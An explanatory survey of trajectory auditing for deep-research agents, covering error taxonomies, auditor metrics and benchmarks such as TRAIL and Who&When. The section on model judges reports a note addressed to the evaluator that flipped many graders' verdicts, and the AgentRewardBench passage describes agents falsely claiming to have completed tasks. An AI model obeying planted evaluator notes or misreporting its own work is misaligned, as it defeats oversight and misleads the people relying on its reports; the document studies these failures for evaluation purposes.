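# Automated trajectory auditing for deep-research agents: using a second model to label process errors

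## What a deep-research run contains and what an audit of it records

A deep-research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web, reading pages and reasoning over many steps. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. Most benchmarks use outcome grading, which means they grade only the final short answer or report. In trajectory auditing, a second language model reads the trajectory, which is the full ordered record of a finished run, and labels the mistakes the agent made. This second model is the auditor, though many papers call it a judge. The mistakes are called process errors, and they count even if the final answer is right.

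### The loop and its log

The usual design goes back to *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, in which a model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is reasoning in ordinary language, and its only effect is to add to the text the model reads before its next step. An action is a tool call, such as a search query, and an observation is what the tool returns. Both are also added to that text, so an error at the second step can still affect the fortieth.

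*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a paper on the reliability of model judges, expresses the same structure in symbols. A run is a triple (q, τ, y) of the query, the trajectory and the final answer. The trajectory τ is a sequence of steps, each a triple (r_t, c_t, s_t) for t from 1 to T, where r_t is the agent's reasoning, c_t is the tool call it chooses and s_t is the tool's response. In common usage, however, the trajectory usually includes the final answer, and the decision to give that answer counts as a last step without a tool call.

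A run is stored as a list of messages. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the transcript, or trajectory, as the complete record of one attempt, including its outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. In the logs that Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected for *SearchAuditor*, the agent's messages contain its reasoning and structured tool calls, and separate tool messages contain the text the tools returned. A six-step run in this format would typically have thirteen messages: the system's instructions, the user's question, five messages with tool calls, five with their results, and the answer.

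Such a log can have gaps because some products hide part of the reasoning. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, had to rebuild trajectories from the web pages on which commercial agents display their progress, and the page for xAI's Grok showed no planning. Liang and colleagues avoided the problem by running only open-weight models (models anyone can download), whose logs contain explicit reasoning. Even then, the log holds only what the model wrote, and Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, repeats a standard warning that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it decided.

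Runs have grown much longer. Yao and colleagues stopped their agent after seven steps on one question set and five on another, because more steps did not help. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for general assistants, sorts its questions into three levels, largely by how many steps human annotators needed: no more than five at the first, roughly five to ten at the second, and any number at the third. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025 the agents of the startup FutureSearch repeated the loop 5 to 15 times in an average run. The 1,243 runs that Liang and colleagues published in 2026 average 36.7 tool calls, 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a short novel. The median run has 39,400 tokens and the longest has 476,600. Three quarters of the text is tool returns, so an auditor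 mostly reads web pages.

The overall direction of these figures is clear, but they are not directly comparable. Some count a human annotator's steps, some count turns of the loop, and some count messages. Liang and colleagues also kept only failed runs, which may well be longer than successful ones.

### One invented run

In this invented run, someone asks an agent how many kilometres of cycle path the fictional city of Norvale had at the end of 2024. The right answer is 212.

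| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Process error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for Norvale's cycle network | Ten links, among them the city transport department's annual report | None |
| 2 | Searches for the length of the network in 2024 | A list headed by an estate agent's blog, with a snippet that mentions "212 km of cycle paths" | None |
| 3 | Concludes that the figure is 212 km without opening the blog, then opens a city page on types of cycle lane | The page, which gives no total | Trusts a weak source |
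| 4 | Sends the query from step 2 again, word for word | The same list | Repeats a tool call |
| 5 | Searches for the department's annual report, although step 1 returned the link | News stories, but no report | Forgets information |
| 6 | Answers "212 km" | Nothing; the run ends | None |

An outcome grader judges only the agent's final output. For example, it might compare the answer "212 km" with the reference answer 212 and mark it correct. Mialon and colleagues grade GAIA this way, by near-exact match to one short answer, which is fast and leaves little room for dispute. A long report has no single string to match, so a person or a model scores the text against a list of criteria. This is still outcome grading if the grader sees only the report.

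An agent that had opened the annual report and copied the figure from it would have earned the same mark. The blog happened to be right this time, but an agent that trusts estate agents' blurbs without checking them will eventually report a wrong number on a later question. An audit records the last column of the table, or some version of it. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real run in which the agent names the right essay on the Crimean War, but the chain of evidence leading to it is unsupported.

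How much of that column an auditor could fill in depends on what the log includes. Without the agent's reasoning, the error at step 3 would be almost impossible to detect, because the log would show only that the agent opened a harmless city page. The repeated query at step 4 would still be visible.

### The forms a label can take

The coarsest label is a yes or no for whether the run contains a process error, and here the answer is yes. This label is easy to score, but it doesn't show a developer what to fix.

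It is more useful to record a failure type for each step, as the table does. The table's three failure types come from the scheme Bosse and colleagues use to label thoughts and tool calls.

Labeling each step is unwieldy in long runs, so Wang and colleagues group consecutive steps that serve one local goal into a span and mark each span as error or non-error. A span is an error if the agent adopts a mistaken or unsupported judgment that bears on the answer, builds on such a judgment, or puts one into the final reply. Failed searches and tentative guesses do not count as errors by themselves, and neither do mistakes the agent recovers from. The invented run has three spans. In the first, steps 1 and 2, the agent looks for the figure, and the span is marked non-error. In the second, steps 3 to 5, the agent tries to confirm the figure but settles on the snippet, so the span is an error. The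 third, step 6, is also an error because the agent answers with a figure it never checked.

The two schemes label the same run differently. The table counts the repeated query as an error, while the span rule treats it as harmless noise. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) explicitly instructs the auditing model not to mark retries. Step 6 has no error in the table but is part of the damage under the span rule. I don't think either scheme is wrong, but the number of errors per run under one can't be compared with the number under the other.

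Only failed runs get a critical step, so the invented run has none. If the blog had said 121 and the agent had answered 121, the critical step would be step 3. Liang and colleagues define it as the earliest decision at which the failure takes hold, such that correcting it would put a right answer back within reach. The bad number first appears at step 2, but the query there was reasonable. In such cases, the annotators blame the tool call if the call itself was faulty, and otherwise the first decision that misuses the result. The mistake becomes visible at step 6, long after the agent made it.

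Zhan and colleagues audit even smaller units. They break the agent's summaries into single claims and its plans into single actions, and give each one a verdict. In this example, the claim is that Norvale had 212 km of cycle path at the end of 2024. The auditor checks whether the material the agent retrieved supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. The verdict depends on what counts as evidence. An auditor that accepts snippets may find the claim supported. A stricter one will find the evidence inadequate because the agent never opened the page and the snippet gives no date. Wang and colleagues have an intermediate category, weak support, for such evidence.

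### Scoring the auditor

Auditors also make mistakes, and measuring them requires reference labels that we have reason to trust. We use the last column of the table as the reference, so steps 3, 4 and 5 contain errors and steps 1, 2 and 6 do not. Now suppose an auditor flags steps 2 and 3.

- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the auditor flags. It caught one of three, so recall is 0.33.
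- Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. One of two is, so precision is 0.50.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free items that it flags, or one minus specificity. It flagged one of three, which gives 0.33.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and comes to 0.40.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, corrected for chance. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The auditor and the reference agree on three of the six steps (1, 3 and 6), so p_o is 0.50. The reference flags half the steps and the auditor flags a third. By chance, both would flag a step one time in six and both would pass it one time in three, so p_e is also 0.50. Kappa is therefore zero, which means the auditor and the reference agree no more often than expected by chance.

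Two more invented auditors make the comparison clearer:

| Steps flagged | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| All six | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The auditor in the bottom row has perfect recall and a higher F1 than the one above it, even though it could have produced its labels without reading the run. Recall therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. Paired discrimination accounts for both by taking the flag rate on runs with planted errors and subtracting the flag rate on the unaltered versions of those runs.

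Another weakness of precision and F1 is that they depend on how common errors are in the test set, which Mohammadi gives as a reason to lead with recall and specificity. If 500 of 1,000 steps contain errors, an auditor with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 raises 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of 0.89. If only 50 steps contain errors, the same auditor raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, and its precision falls to 0.30.

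An auditor's score also depends on whether errors are labeled by step or by run. The auditor that flagged steps 2 and 3 found one of the three errors, but it would be marked correct if the label covered only whether the run contained an error.

### Why people do not label every run

Careful human reading is the obvious reference for an audit, but it takes long enough to make a model worth considering. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, two annotators with master's degrees in computer science and fact-checking experience independently labelled the same 20 runs. Each run held about 155 actions and 286 claims, or about 8,800 units in total. At 10 to 20 seconds per unit, one pass by one annotator took 25 to 50 hours, or between one and a quarter and two and a half hours per run. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 before discussing their disagreements, and the whole procedure had three rounds.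 If both annotators reread everything in each round, the 20 runs took 150 to 300 person-hours.

Even 25 to 50 hours looks low, because annotating 8,800 units at 10 to 20 seconds each takes that long without counting the time to read each trajectory from start to finish beforehand, as the protocol required, or the discussions afterwards. That estimate also covers only twenty runs. A benchmark that puts 100 questions to six agents produces 600 runs, and one annotator would need 750 to 1,500 hours to go through them once at the same rate.

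Labeling spans instead of single claims saves some expert time, but the work is still slow. The seven experts who labeled spans for Wang and colleagues each spent more than 300 hours on a corpus of 2,790 runs, or at least 45 minutes of expert time per run, even though two language models had proposed candidate errors in advance. Liang and colleagues, who call unguided reading of their logs "prohibitively slow", also had a model propose the suspect regions first.

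So people label a sample, which is used to test or correct the auditor that labels the rest. Anthropic likewise treats human judgment as the gold standard for calibrating model-based graders. But an annotator who starts from a model's list of suspected errors may be slower to notice what the model missed, even when told to add to the list. Liang and colleagues also had the resources for only one annotator per run, so they had no second set of labels for computing a kappa.

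## Up to May 2025: from grading answers to searching agent logs for errors

In early 2025 the best-known tests of web-searching agents graded only the answer. GAIA has 466 questions, each with a number, a few words or a short list as its answer. A script standardizes capitalization, punctuation and number formats, then compares the agent's answer with the reference. *BrowseComp* (2025), by Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI, also uses short answers. Its 1,266 questions are hard to answer but easy to check, and their writers started from a fact and worked backwards. One question asks for the title of a conference paper whose first author studied at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author studied at the University of Pennsylvania. Finding the title may require going through thousands of papers, but a proposed title can be confirmed in a few minutes. A language model grades the answers, but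 it only has to decide whether each one matches a short reference answer.

### Why grade only the answer

One obvious reason to grade only final answers is speed. A computer compares 466 strings almost instantly, whereas Zhan and colleagues' annotators needed more than an hour per run. The result is also hard to dispute, because the reference answer is fixed before the agent runs. Nobody can change the standard afterwards to favour a model, and anyone who has the answers can repeat the grading.

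The design of BrowseComp provides a better argument. An agent has almost no chance of guessing one title among thousands, so a right answer is decent evidence that the search worked. Luck also tends to even out over many questions. An agent that relies on weak sources may still get one question right, as in the Norvale run, but a few hundred questions should be enough to expose it. If the aim is only to rank agents, process labels may add very little.

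Mialon and colleagues deliberately left the trajectory out of GAIA's scoring because different paths can lead to the same answer and they saw no simple way to grade them. Anthropic's engineers still make a similar argument in their 2026 guide to agent evaluations. They have found that tests requiring certain tool calls in a certain order are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. They usually prefer to grade what the agent produced.

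This is a good argument against comparing a run with a prescribed path, but a much weaker one against an auditor that checks whether each claim had support, because an agent can take an unexpected route and still support its claims. The same guide recommends that developers of research agents check whether the sources support the claims and whether the agent consulted authoritative sources. Anthropic's engineers also tell developers to read transcripts, partly to find out whether the graders work. Hardly anyone objects to examining the process, but many developers doubt that a process score deserves as much trust as an answer score.

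### Step labels in mathematics

The idea of labelling steps came from researchers who were training models to do mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on grade-school word problems, rewarding some for right final answers and others for right steps. Both kinds of training led to similar rates of wrong answers, and rewarding answers took far fewer labels. Among solutions with right final answers, Uesato and colleagues reduced the share containing a reasoning error from 14.0%, the best previous result, to 3.4%. This required either step labels or a reward model (a model that scores solutions) whose scores resembled step labels.

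Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI moved to competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Annotators marked each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used both to pick the most promising of 1,860 attempts at each of 500 problems. The pick was correct for 78.2% of the problems with the model trained on step labels and 72.4% with the model trained on final answers. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%.

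Unlike in the DeepMind study, step labels here improved the final answers too. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels, which probably explains the difference. Their two reward models also learned from different sets of solutions, so the six-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, though step labels also did better in smaller experiments with matched data.

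A reader can't check the steps of a web search this way. In a worked solution, everything needed to judge a line is on the page. If a student writes 7 × 8 = 54, the line is wrong, and any step that depends on it is unsound. A search query is neither true nor false. The query at step 5 of the Norvale run was a mistake only because step 1 had already returned the link, and it would have been a sensible opening query. To judge whether the agent opened the right page, an annotator may have to visit the pages it passed over, some of which will have changed since. Stopping at the first mistake doesn't work well either, because an agent often recovers from one later in the run.

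### Language models as graders

Judging such steps takes some understanding of context, and by 2023 researchers had begun to use language models for judgments that need it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made the practice common. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared the choices with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other.

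They also tested the three models for three biases. When the same two answers were shown in the opposite order, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. All three mostly favoured whichever answer came first. To test for a bias towards length, they padded answers with reworded copies of the answers' own list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. The third test was whether models prefer their own text. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 points higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and Zheng and colleagues thought their data too thin to settle the matter.

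Newer graders have smaller biases of the same kinds. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return a verdict and a probability without writing text, alongside Claude and GPT models. On one benchmark, the strongest decision models changed 8% to 13% of their verdicts when the answers appeared in a different order. GPT-5.6 without extended reasoning lost 11 points of accuracy when the worse answer was more elaborate.

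An auditor reads one run instead of comparing two, so order effects matter less for it. Another of Subramanian's tests is more relevant to auditing. He ended the wrong answer with a note addressed to the evaluator. The note overturned at most 2.3% of the Claude and GPT models' correct verdicts, but between 17% and 49% of those from nine decision models. An auditor mostly reads text from web pages written by strangers, and any of those pages could contain such a note.

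### Did the web agent succeed?

By early 2025 several groups were using language models to judge whether a web agent had completed its task, and some were training new agents on the runs that passed. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested how well such verdicts match those of experts. They collected 1,302 runs in which four models attempted 351 tasks, such as shopping, posting on forums and updating schedules in office software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and recorded for each run whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it had repeated actions without making progress. Twelve model-based judges then graded the same runs.

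The judges in this study were tested on detecting successful runs, so precision is the share of approved runs that actually succeeded. None of the twelve judges reached 70%. The best, GPT-4o with a text version of the final web page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. Lù and colleagues concluded that the judges were not yet reliable enough to measure what agents can do or to select training data. These scores are now out of date, because newer models have replaced those the judges ran on, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

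The low precision is partly due to how rarely the agents succeeded. According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a reanalysis of these runs, the experts passed only 17% of the weakest agent's runs and 33% of the strongest's. If a quarter of all runs succeed, a judge with GPT-4o's scores approves only about one in eight failed runs. In the reanalysis, the GPT-4o judge approved between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent.

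Judged against the experts' labels, the original benchmarks' grading rules were far too strict, with a recall of 55.9%. One task on WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of real websites, is to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers "The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park" fails, because the rule accepts only the park's name. GAIA reduces this risk by specifying exactly how agents should format an answer, but grades based on string comparison are still open to dispute if the rule is badly written.

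| Agent | Success on WebArena, experts | GPT-4o judge | Benchmark's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

In this table, the judge overestimates every agent's success rate and the rules underestimate it. Both also rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts' labels put GPT-4o nine points ahead. Those labels are not perfect either. A second annotator checked only GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed on success in 89.3% of them.

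The published results are much worse for the questions about side effects and repetition, which come closest to an audit. Given the text version of the page, GPT-4o mini caught 71% of the runs that had side effects, but only 7% of its side-effect flags were correct. Its repetition flags were correct 79% of the time, but it missed more than half of the repetitive runs. It did better on repetition when it was given neither the page text nor a screenshot, perhaps because a loop is easiest to notice in a bare list of actions.

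Lù and colleagues also read through the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and found that many occurred because the judge accepted the agent's false claims. In one run, the agent failed several times to filter a table by an ID, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its reasoning. In another, the user wanted to open the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened one from the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge approved. A judge with only the agent's account and a final page has little evidence to check such claims against.

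One remedy is to let the judge check the evidence itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools for searching the web and inspecting files, databases and office documents, and tested them on 516 runs. Their average F1 was 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than for judges that only read text, but many of their verdicts were still wrong.

### Which step sank the run?

A developer who knows only that a run failed doesn't know what to repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a language model could find the step responsible for the failure. Its dataset, Who&When, has 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, a similar set of web tasks. All the runs come from multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents with different roles take turns, so the auditor has to name both an agent and a step.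 An algorithm assembled the team of agents for 126 of the runs, which average 8.7 steps by the count in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average 51.6 steps.

The target is what Zhang and colleagues call the decisive error, a forerunner of the critical step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that keeps everything in τ before step t, replaces the action at step t with a correct one, and has the later steps follow correctly. The mistake at step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

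The definition is clear, but a log does not show τ⁽ᵗ⁾, so the three expert annotators had to judge for themselves what would have happened. They spent 84 hours on the 184 runs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the models' poor scores largely to benchmarks that accept only one answer when several are defensible. A later dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders created its 12,326 failed runs by planting an error in each of a set of successful runs.

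Zhang and colleagues tried three methods of searching a log, and other researchers later used these methods as baselines on failed search runs. The failed version of the Norvale run shows how the three methods differ. In that version, the blog and the final answer both have 121, and the critical step is step 3.

- **All at once.** The model reads the question and the whole log, then names an agent and a step. It may well choose step 6, where the wrong answer is in plain view.
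- **Step by step.** The model sees the log one step at a time and decides after each whether that step contains a mistake. The search ends at the first yes. If the model objects to step 2 because the wrong number turns up there, it never gets to step 3.
- **Binary search.** The model decides whether the mistake is in the first or the second half of the log, then repeats the choice within that half until one step is left. For Norvale it must first choose steps 1 to 3 over steps 4 to 6, even though the damage is easiest to see in the later half.

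Step-by-step reading and binary search both become less accurate as runs get longer, because each additional judgment is another chance for error. If the model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, reading step by step gives it an 81% chance of reaching a mistake at step 5 without a false alarm (0.95⁴), but only a 23% chance if the mistake is at step 30 (0.95²⁹). Binary search on a 52-step log takes up to six choices, and a model that gets each choice right 70% of the time gets all six right only 12% of the time. Reading the whole log at once avoids this accumulation of errors, but the model then has to pick one step out of a long text.

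The table shows the share of runs in which the model identified exactly the right step without being given the correct answer to the question. The GPT-4o figures are from Zhang and colleagues. The Opus 5 figures are from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), which repeated two of the procedures.

| Procedure | GPT-4o, short runs | GPT-4o, long runs | Opus 5, short runs | Opus 5, long runs |
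|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 13.5% | 3.5% | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| Binary search | 16.6% | 6.9% | – | – |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

On the short runs, GPT-4o did worse than a random guess with every procedure. It did better when it also had the correct answer to the question, reaching 25.5% when reading step by step. The study's main results, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, are averages over both kinds of run, both with and without the correct answer. The first figure comes from reading all at once, which was best for naming the agent, and the second from reading step by step, which was best for naming the step.

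The differences on the long runs are too small to rank the procedures. With so few logs, 8.8% means five correct and 3.5% means two. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step would have been right in 12.1% of the long runs, more than GPT-4o achieved with any of the three procedures. A simple text score based on error messages, repetition and drift from the task reached 17.2%. GPT-4o also reached 17.2% in that paper's own test, so its accuracy evidently depends a good deal on the setup. On the short runs, GPT-4o reached 30.2%, compared with 12.7% for the text score.

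The methods differed more clearly in token use than in accuracy. On the long runs, reading the whole log at once took about 17,000 tokens per run, binary search 35,000 and step-by-step reading 88,000. Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the procedures, using the whole log to identify the agent at fault and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy to 12.3% and used 149,000 tokens.

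Some of the 2025 results were more encouraging. Reading the whole log at once gave a guess within five steps of the right one in 43% of the long runs, which could still save an engineer a lot of reading. All three procedures also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible across the Magentic-One runs. Labels that are usually wrong about a single run can still give a usable tally, provided the mistakes aren't all biased in the same direction.

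As the table shows, the scores from 2025 no longer reflect what models can do, although even Opus 5 misses the exact step in about three quarters of the long runs. Bakish and colleagues' best system first turns the log into a graph of how agents' outputs influenced one another. It reached 55.2% on short runs and 29.3% on long ones. The layout of the log matters especially for weaker models. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without changing the text, Claude Sonnet 4's score on the short runs rose from 20.6% to 48.4%.

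### Finding every error in a log

Who&When labels one mistake per failed run. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set out to label every mistake, in successful runs as well as failed ones. The team works at Patronus AI, a company that builds evaluation tools. The dataset has 148 logs with 841 labelled errors, nearly six per log. About four fifths of the logs come from Open Deep Research, Hugging Face's open-source version of a deep-research agent, working on GAIA questions. The rest come from a coding agent working on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. The researchers gave the coding agent constraints, such as output limits, to provoke mistakes.

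TRAIL's logs use the format of ordinary monitoring software, which divides a run into "spans". A span here is a single model call or tool call, not a group of steps. Of the 1,987 spans, 575 contain at least one error.

The taxonomy has three branches. Reasoning errors include invented facts, misread tool outputs, poor retrieval and badly formatted output. System errors include timeouts, missing pages and refused logins. Planning errors include drifting from the goal, losing track of earlier information and calling a tool again for no reason. In the Norvale run, the repeated query at step 4 would count as "resource abuse" and the forgotten link at step 5 as a "context handling failure". No category covers source quality, so trusting the blog at step 3 has no obvious place, which is a serious gap for research agents. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the labels,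 so a high score on TRAIL is better evidence that a model catches malformed output than that it catches bad research.

Four annotators with software debugging experience labelled the logs. Labelling and checking each log took close to two hours. Reviewers went over 63 of the logs and changed the labels on between 5% and 6% of spans, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But the reviewers could see the existing labels, and two annotators working separately might well have agreed less. The annotators also checked nothing outside the log, so they could have accepted a confident claim that came from an inaccurate web page.

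The main score, joint accuracy, gives credit only if the model identifies both the right span and the right type of error. The best model in May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the GAIA logs and 5.0% on the coding logs. On the GAIA logs, OpenAI's o3 found the right span almost as often as Gemini (53.5% against 54.6%) but seldom identified the right type as well, and its joint score was 9.2%. Scores were low partly because the logs were long. The average GAIA log had 287,000 tokens and the longest had 7.5 million, while the coding logs were too long for three of the eight models. Nearly every model scored zero on context handling failures, in which the agent loses information from much earlier in the log.

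When Deshpande and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort from low to high, its location accuracy rose from 33.1% to 53.5%. They report that every measure improved with effort, but joint accuracy was highest at the medium setting (10.4%).

These scores are also out of date, though a newer model alone did not improve on them. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) gave whole GAIA logs to GPT-5.4 and got a joint accuracy of 14.6%, below Gemini's result of a year earlier. They then had the same model judge each call separately and check the whole run for problems such as repetition. Joint accuracy rose to 61.6%, and reached 63.8% on the coding logs. Unlike the step-by-step procedure in Who&When, this system continues after it flags an error, so one false alarm doesn't keep it from checking the remaining steps.

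The size of the gain warrants some caution. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and the system is their own. They also define joint accuracy as the share of predicted errors that match a human label. This is a form of precision, so an auditor can score well on it and still miss many errors.

They found faults in TRAIL's labels too. In one run, the agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators attributed the error to the tool call at steps 4 and 5, but to the model call that produced the arguments at steps 6 and 7. An auditor that consistently blamed the model call would be marked wrong at steps 4 and 5, even though that choice is reasonable.

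## May 2025: FutureSearch labels its agents' runs step by step

In May 2025, the same month as TRAIL, Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch used a model to find out which errors their own web research agents made. TRAIL's annotators had read logs to measure how well models detect errors. The FutureSearch team had hundreds of logs from a new benchmark, Deep Research Bench, and could not read them all closely, so they had OpenAI's o3 answer narrow questions about single steps. They published the resulting error rates for six models.

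### The tasks and the frozen web

Deep Research Bench had 89 tasks in May 2025, in eight categories.

| Category | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Find Number | The highest score any agent has reached on the benchmark Cybench | 0 or 1 |
| Derive Number | The months between the release of Google's PaLM 540B and of the first open model to beat it on a standard test | 0 or 1 |
| Find Original Source | The origin of a newspaper's claim about AI-generated propaganda | 0 or 1 |
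| Find Dataset | Data on the number of big AI labs in China | Recall |
| Gather Evidence | Twenty items of evidence on the environmental impact of language models | Recall |
| Populate Reference Class | All major AI data centres in the United States | F1 or recall |
| Compile Dataset | US software developer jobs for each year from 2019 to 2023 | F1 or recall |
| Validate Claim | The probability that Tesla announced a hydrogen car called the Model H | Distance from human analysts' estimate |

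The scoring is outcome grading, but in Find Number it also covers some of the evidence. An agent earns the point only if the number is right, a quoted passage from a web page supports it, and the page is at least as reliable as the reference source. The Norvale answer would score zero under this rule because an estate agent's blog is less reliable than the transport department's annual report.

Pages on the live web change, so a score from May might be impossible to reproduce in August. To avoid this, Bosse and colleagues built RetroSearch, which imitates Google on a stored set of pages. When an agent sends a query, the system runs a real Google search and drops every result it has no stored copy of. Gemini 2.5 Flash then writes new snippets from the opening of each stored page, and the agent receives the list in Google's usual format. A second tool lets the agent read a stored page, usually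 in full.

The best agent on the live web ran on o3 and scored 0.51 out of 1. On the frozen web, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied at 0.46. Bosse and colleagues estimated even a perfect agent would score only about 0.8, because some grading is subjective and some reference answers may be wrong. They thought a smart generalist with plenty of time would reach that level.

Another benchmark with almost the same name, *DeepResearch Bench*, from June 2025, is unrelated to FutureSearch's audit. It consists of 100 PhD-level tasks in 22 fields, which agents answer with long reports.

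### Fifteen ways for a step to fail

Bosse and colleagues first read many runs themselves, then drew up a list of failures that a model might be able to detect. The list has separate failures for the loop's thoughts, actions and observations.

| Part | Failure | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Hallucination | An invented detail, such as a first name for an author whom the page cites only by surname |
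| Thought | Included tool call | A tool call written inside the thought |
| Thought | Mistake in reasoning | A wrong inference, such as taking the best result in an old paper for the current record |
| Thought | Invalidated approach | A proposal to try something that has already failed |
| Thought | Gullibility | Uncritical trust in a low-quality source |
| Thought | Missed the point | Pursuit of something the task does not ask for |
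| Action | Hallucination | Information that appears neither in the thought nor earlier in the run |
| Action | Incompatible tool call | A call that does not fit the preceding thought |
| Action | Mistake in tool usage | Incorrect use of a tool |
| Action | Incorrect tool call | Wrong input, such as several questions for a tool that takes one |
| Action | Repeated tool calls | A call the agent has already made |
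| Action | Forgets information | A call that earlier material could have improved, such as a search for an article whose link the agent already has |
| Observation | Blocked | A website that refuses access |
| Observation | Garbled text | An unreadable page |
| Observation | Page not found | A 404 error |

The categories overlap, and Bosse and colleagues did not intend them to be exclusive or complete. An agent that sends the same query twice has repeated a call, but it may also have forgotten the first result. "Mistake in tool usage" and "incorrect tool call" are hard to tell apart even from their definitions. The observation failures are different, since a page blocked by a website is the agent's mistake only if the agent keeps trying to open it.

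### One question per call

In each call, o3 answered one question about one step. To check step 5 of the Norvale run for forgotten information, o3 would get the relevant part of the log with that step's tool call highlighted. It would only decide whether earlier material could have improved that tool call. It would check in a separate call whether the agent had repeated itself at step 5. With three checks and six steps, the whole run would take 18 calls to o3.

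Bosse and colleagues also tried showing a model the entire log and asking it to list any issues. This produced many false alarms and caught only a small fraction of the failures they were looking for. They publish no figures for the comparison and do not explain the result, but two reasons seem likely. An open request does not define what counts as an issue, so the model can fill its list with quibbles about wording. The request also does not prompt the model to compare distant steps, which the model must do to catch the forgotten link in the Norvale run. The narrow question directs the model to the right comparison, out of 15 possible pairs of steps in a six-step run and 91 in a 14-step run.

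Later results also support this. GPT-5.4 did far better on TRAIL when Madvil and colleagues had it judge each call separately. *Time to REFLECT* tested judges on planted errors and also found that their performance varies substantially with the size of the unit they judge.

An auditor with narrow questions finds only what somebody thought to ask about, and it needs many model calls. Bosse and colleagues audited 16 to 32 runs for each of six models. The six models' average run lengths add up to 63 steps, so the audit covered roughly 1,000 to 2,000 steps. The three checks they reported would have taken 3,000 to 6,000 calls, and running every applicable check on the list could have taken 14,000 to 27,000.

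Auditing a run this way cost more than producing it, so the audit covered few runs. Each of the eleven agents in the main comparison attempted all 89 tasks twice in each environment, for 178 runs per agent. Applying three checks to all the runs in one environment would take around 60,000 calls, assuming the other agents' runs were about as long as the audited ones.

### Why only three checks remained

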